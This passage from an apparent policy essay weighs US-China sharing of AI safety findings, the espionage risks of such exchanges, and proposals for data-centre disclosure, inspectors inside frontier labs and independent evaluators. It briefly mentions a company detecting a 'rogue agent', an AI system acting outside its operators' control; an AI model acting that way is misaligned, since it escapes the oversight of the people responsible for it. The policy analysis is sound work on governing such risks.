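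A country that shares safety findings can benefit even if it gets nothing back. The United States would be safer if Chinese developers learned from the Hugging Face attack, whether or not they ever disclosed an accident of their own. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has said that honestly showing China what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence China".

### Intelligence gathering

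Any exchange of safety information can also be a way to spy. A researcher who asks how a company detected a rogue agent may reveal what their own laboratory is struggling with. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, sees this as a reason to talk. She said in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

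Chu added that without such contact the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would confirm Beijing's suspicions. The December report that the CIA was briefing American laboratories on Chinese AI gives Chinese researchers another reason to say little in these meetings.

Some proposals would require each country to reveal much more. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Each could then judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. But governments use spies to learn such things, and each side would have to trust that the other's updates were complete.

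AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, where they could read internal messages, work records and code, and monitor how the companies use their compute. This would make cheating much harder, and the two countries would not have to wait for better verification technology. But it would also show Chinese inspectors many of the methods that American companies work hardest to protect. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's published assessment of its research, so it is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials reading its code.

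Using independent evaluators, as in Amodei's first step, would expose far less, because they could see a company's methods but tell foreign governments only whether the company had kept its commitments. China would have to trust evaluators who so far are mostly American or British, and the United States would have to trust whoever did the same job at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Both countries could start by having evaluators check a narrow claim, such as how much compute one training run used.
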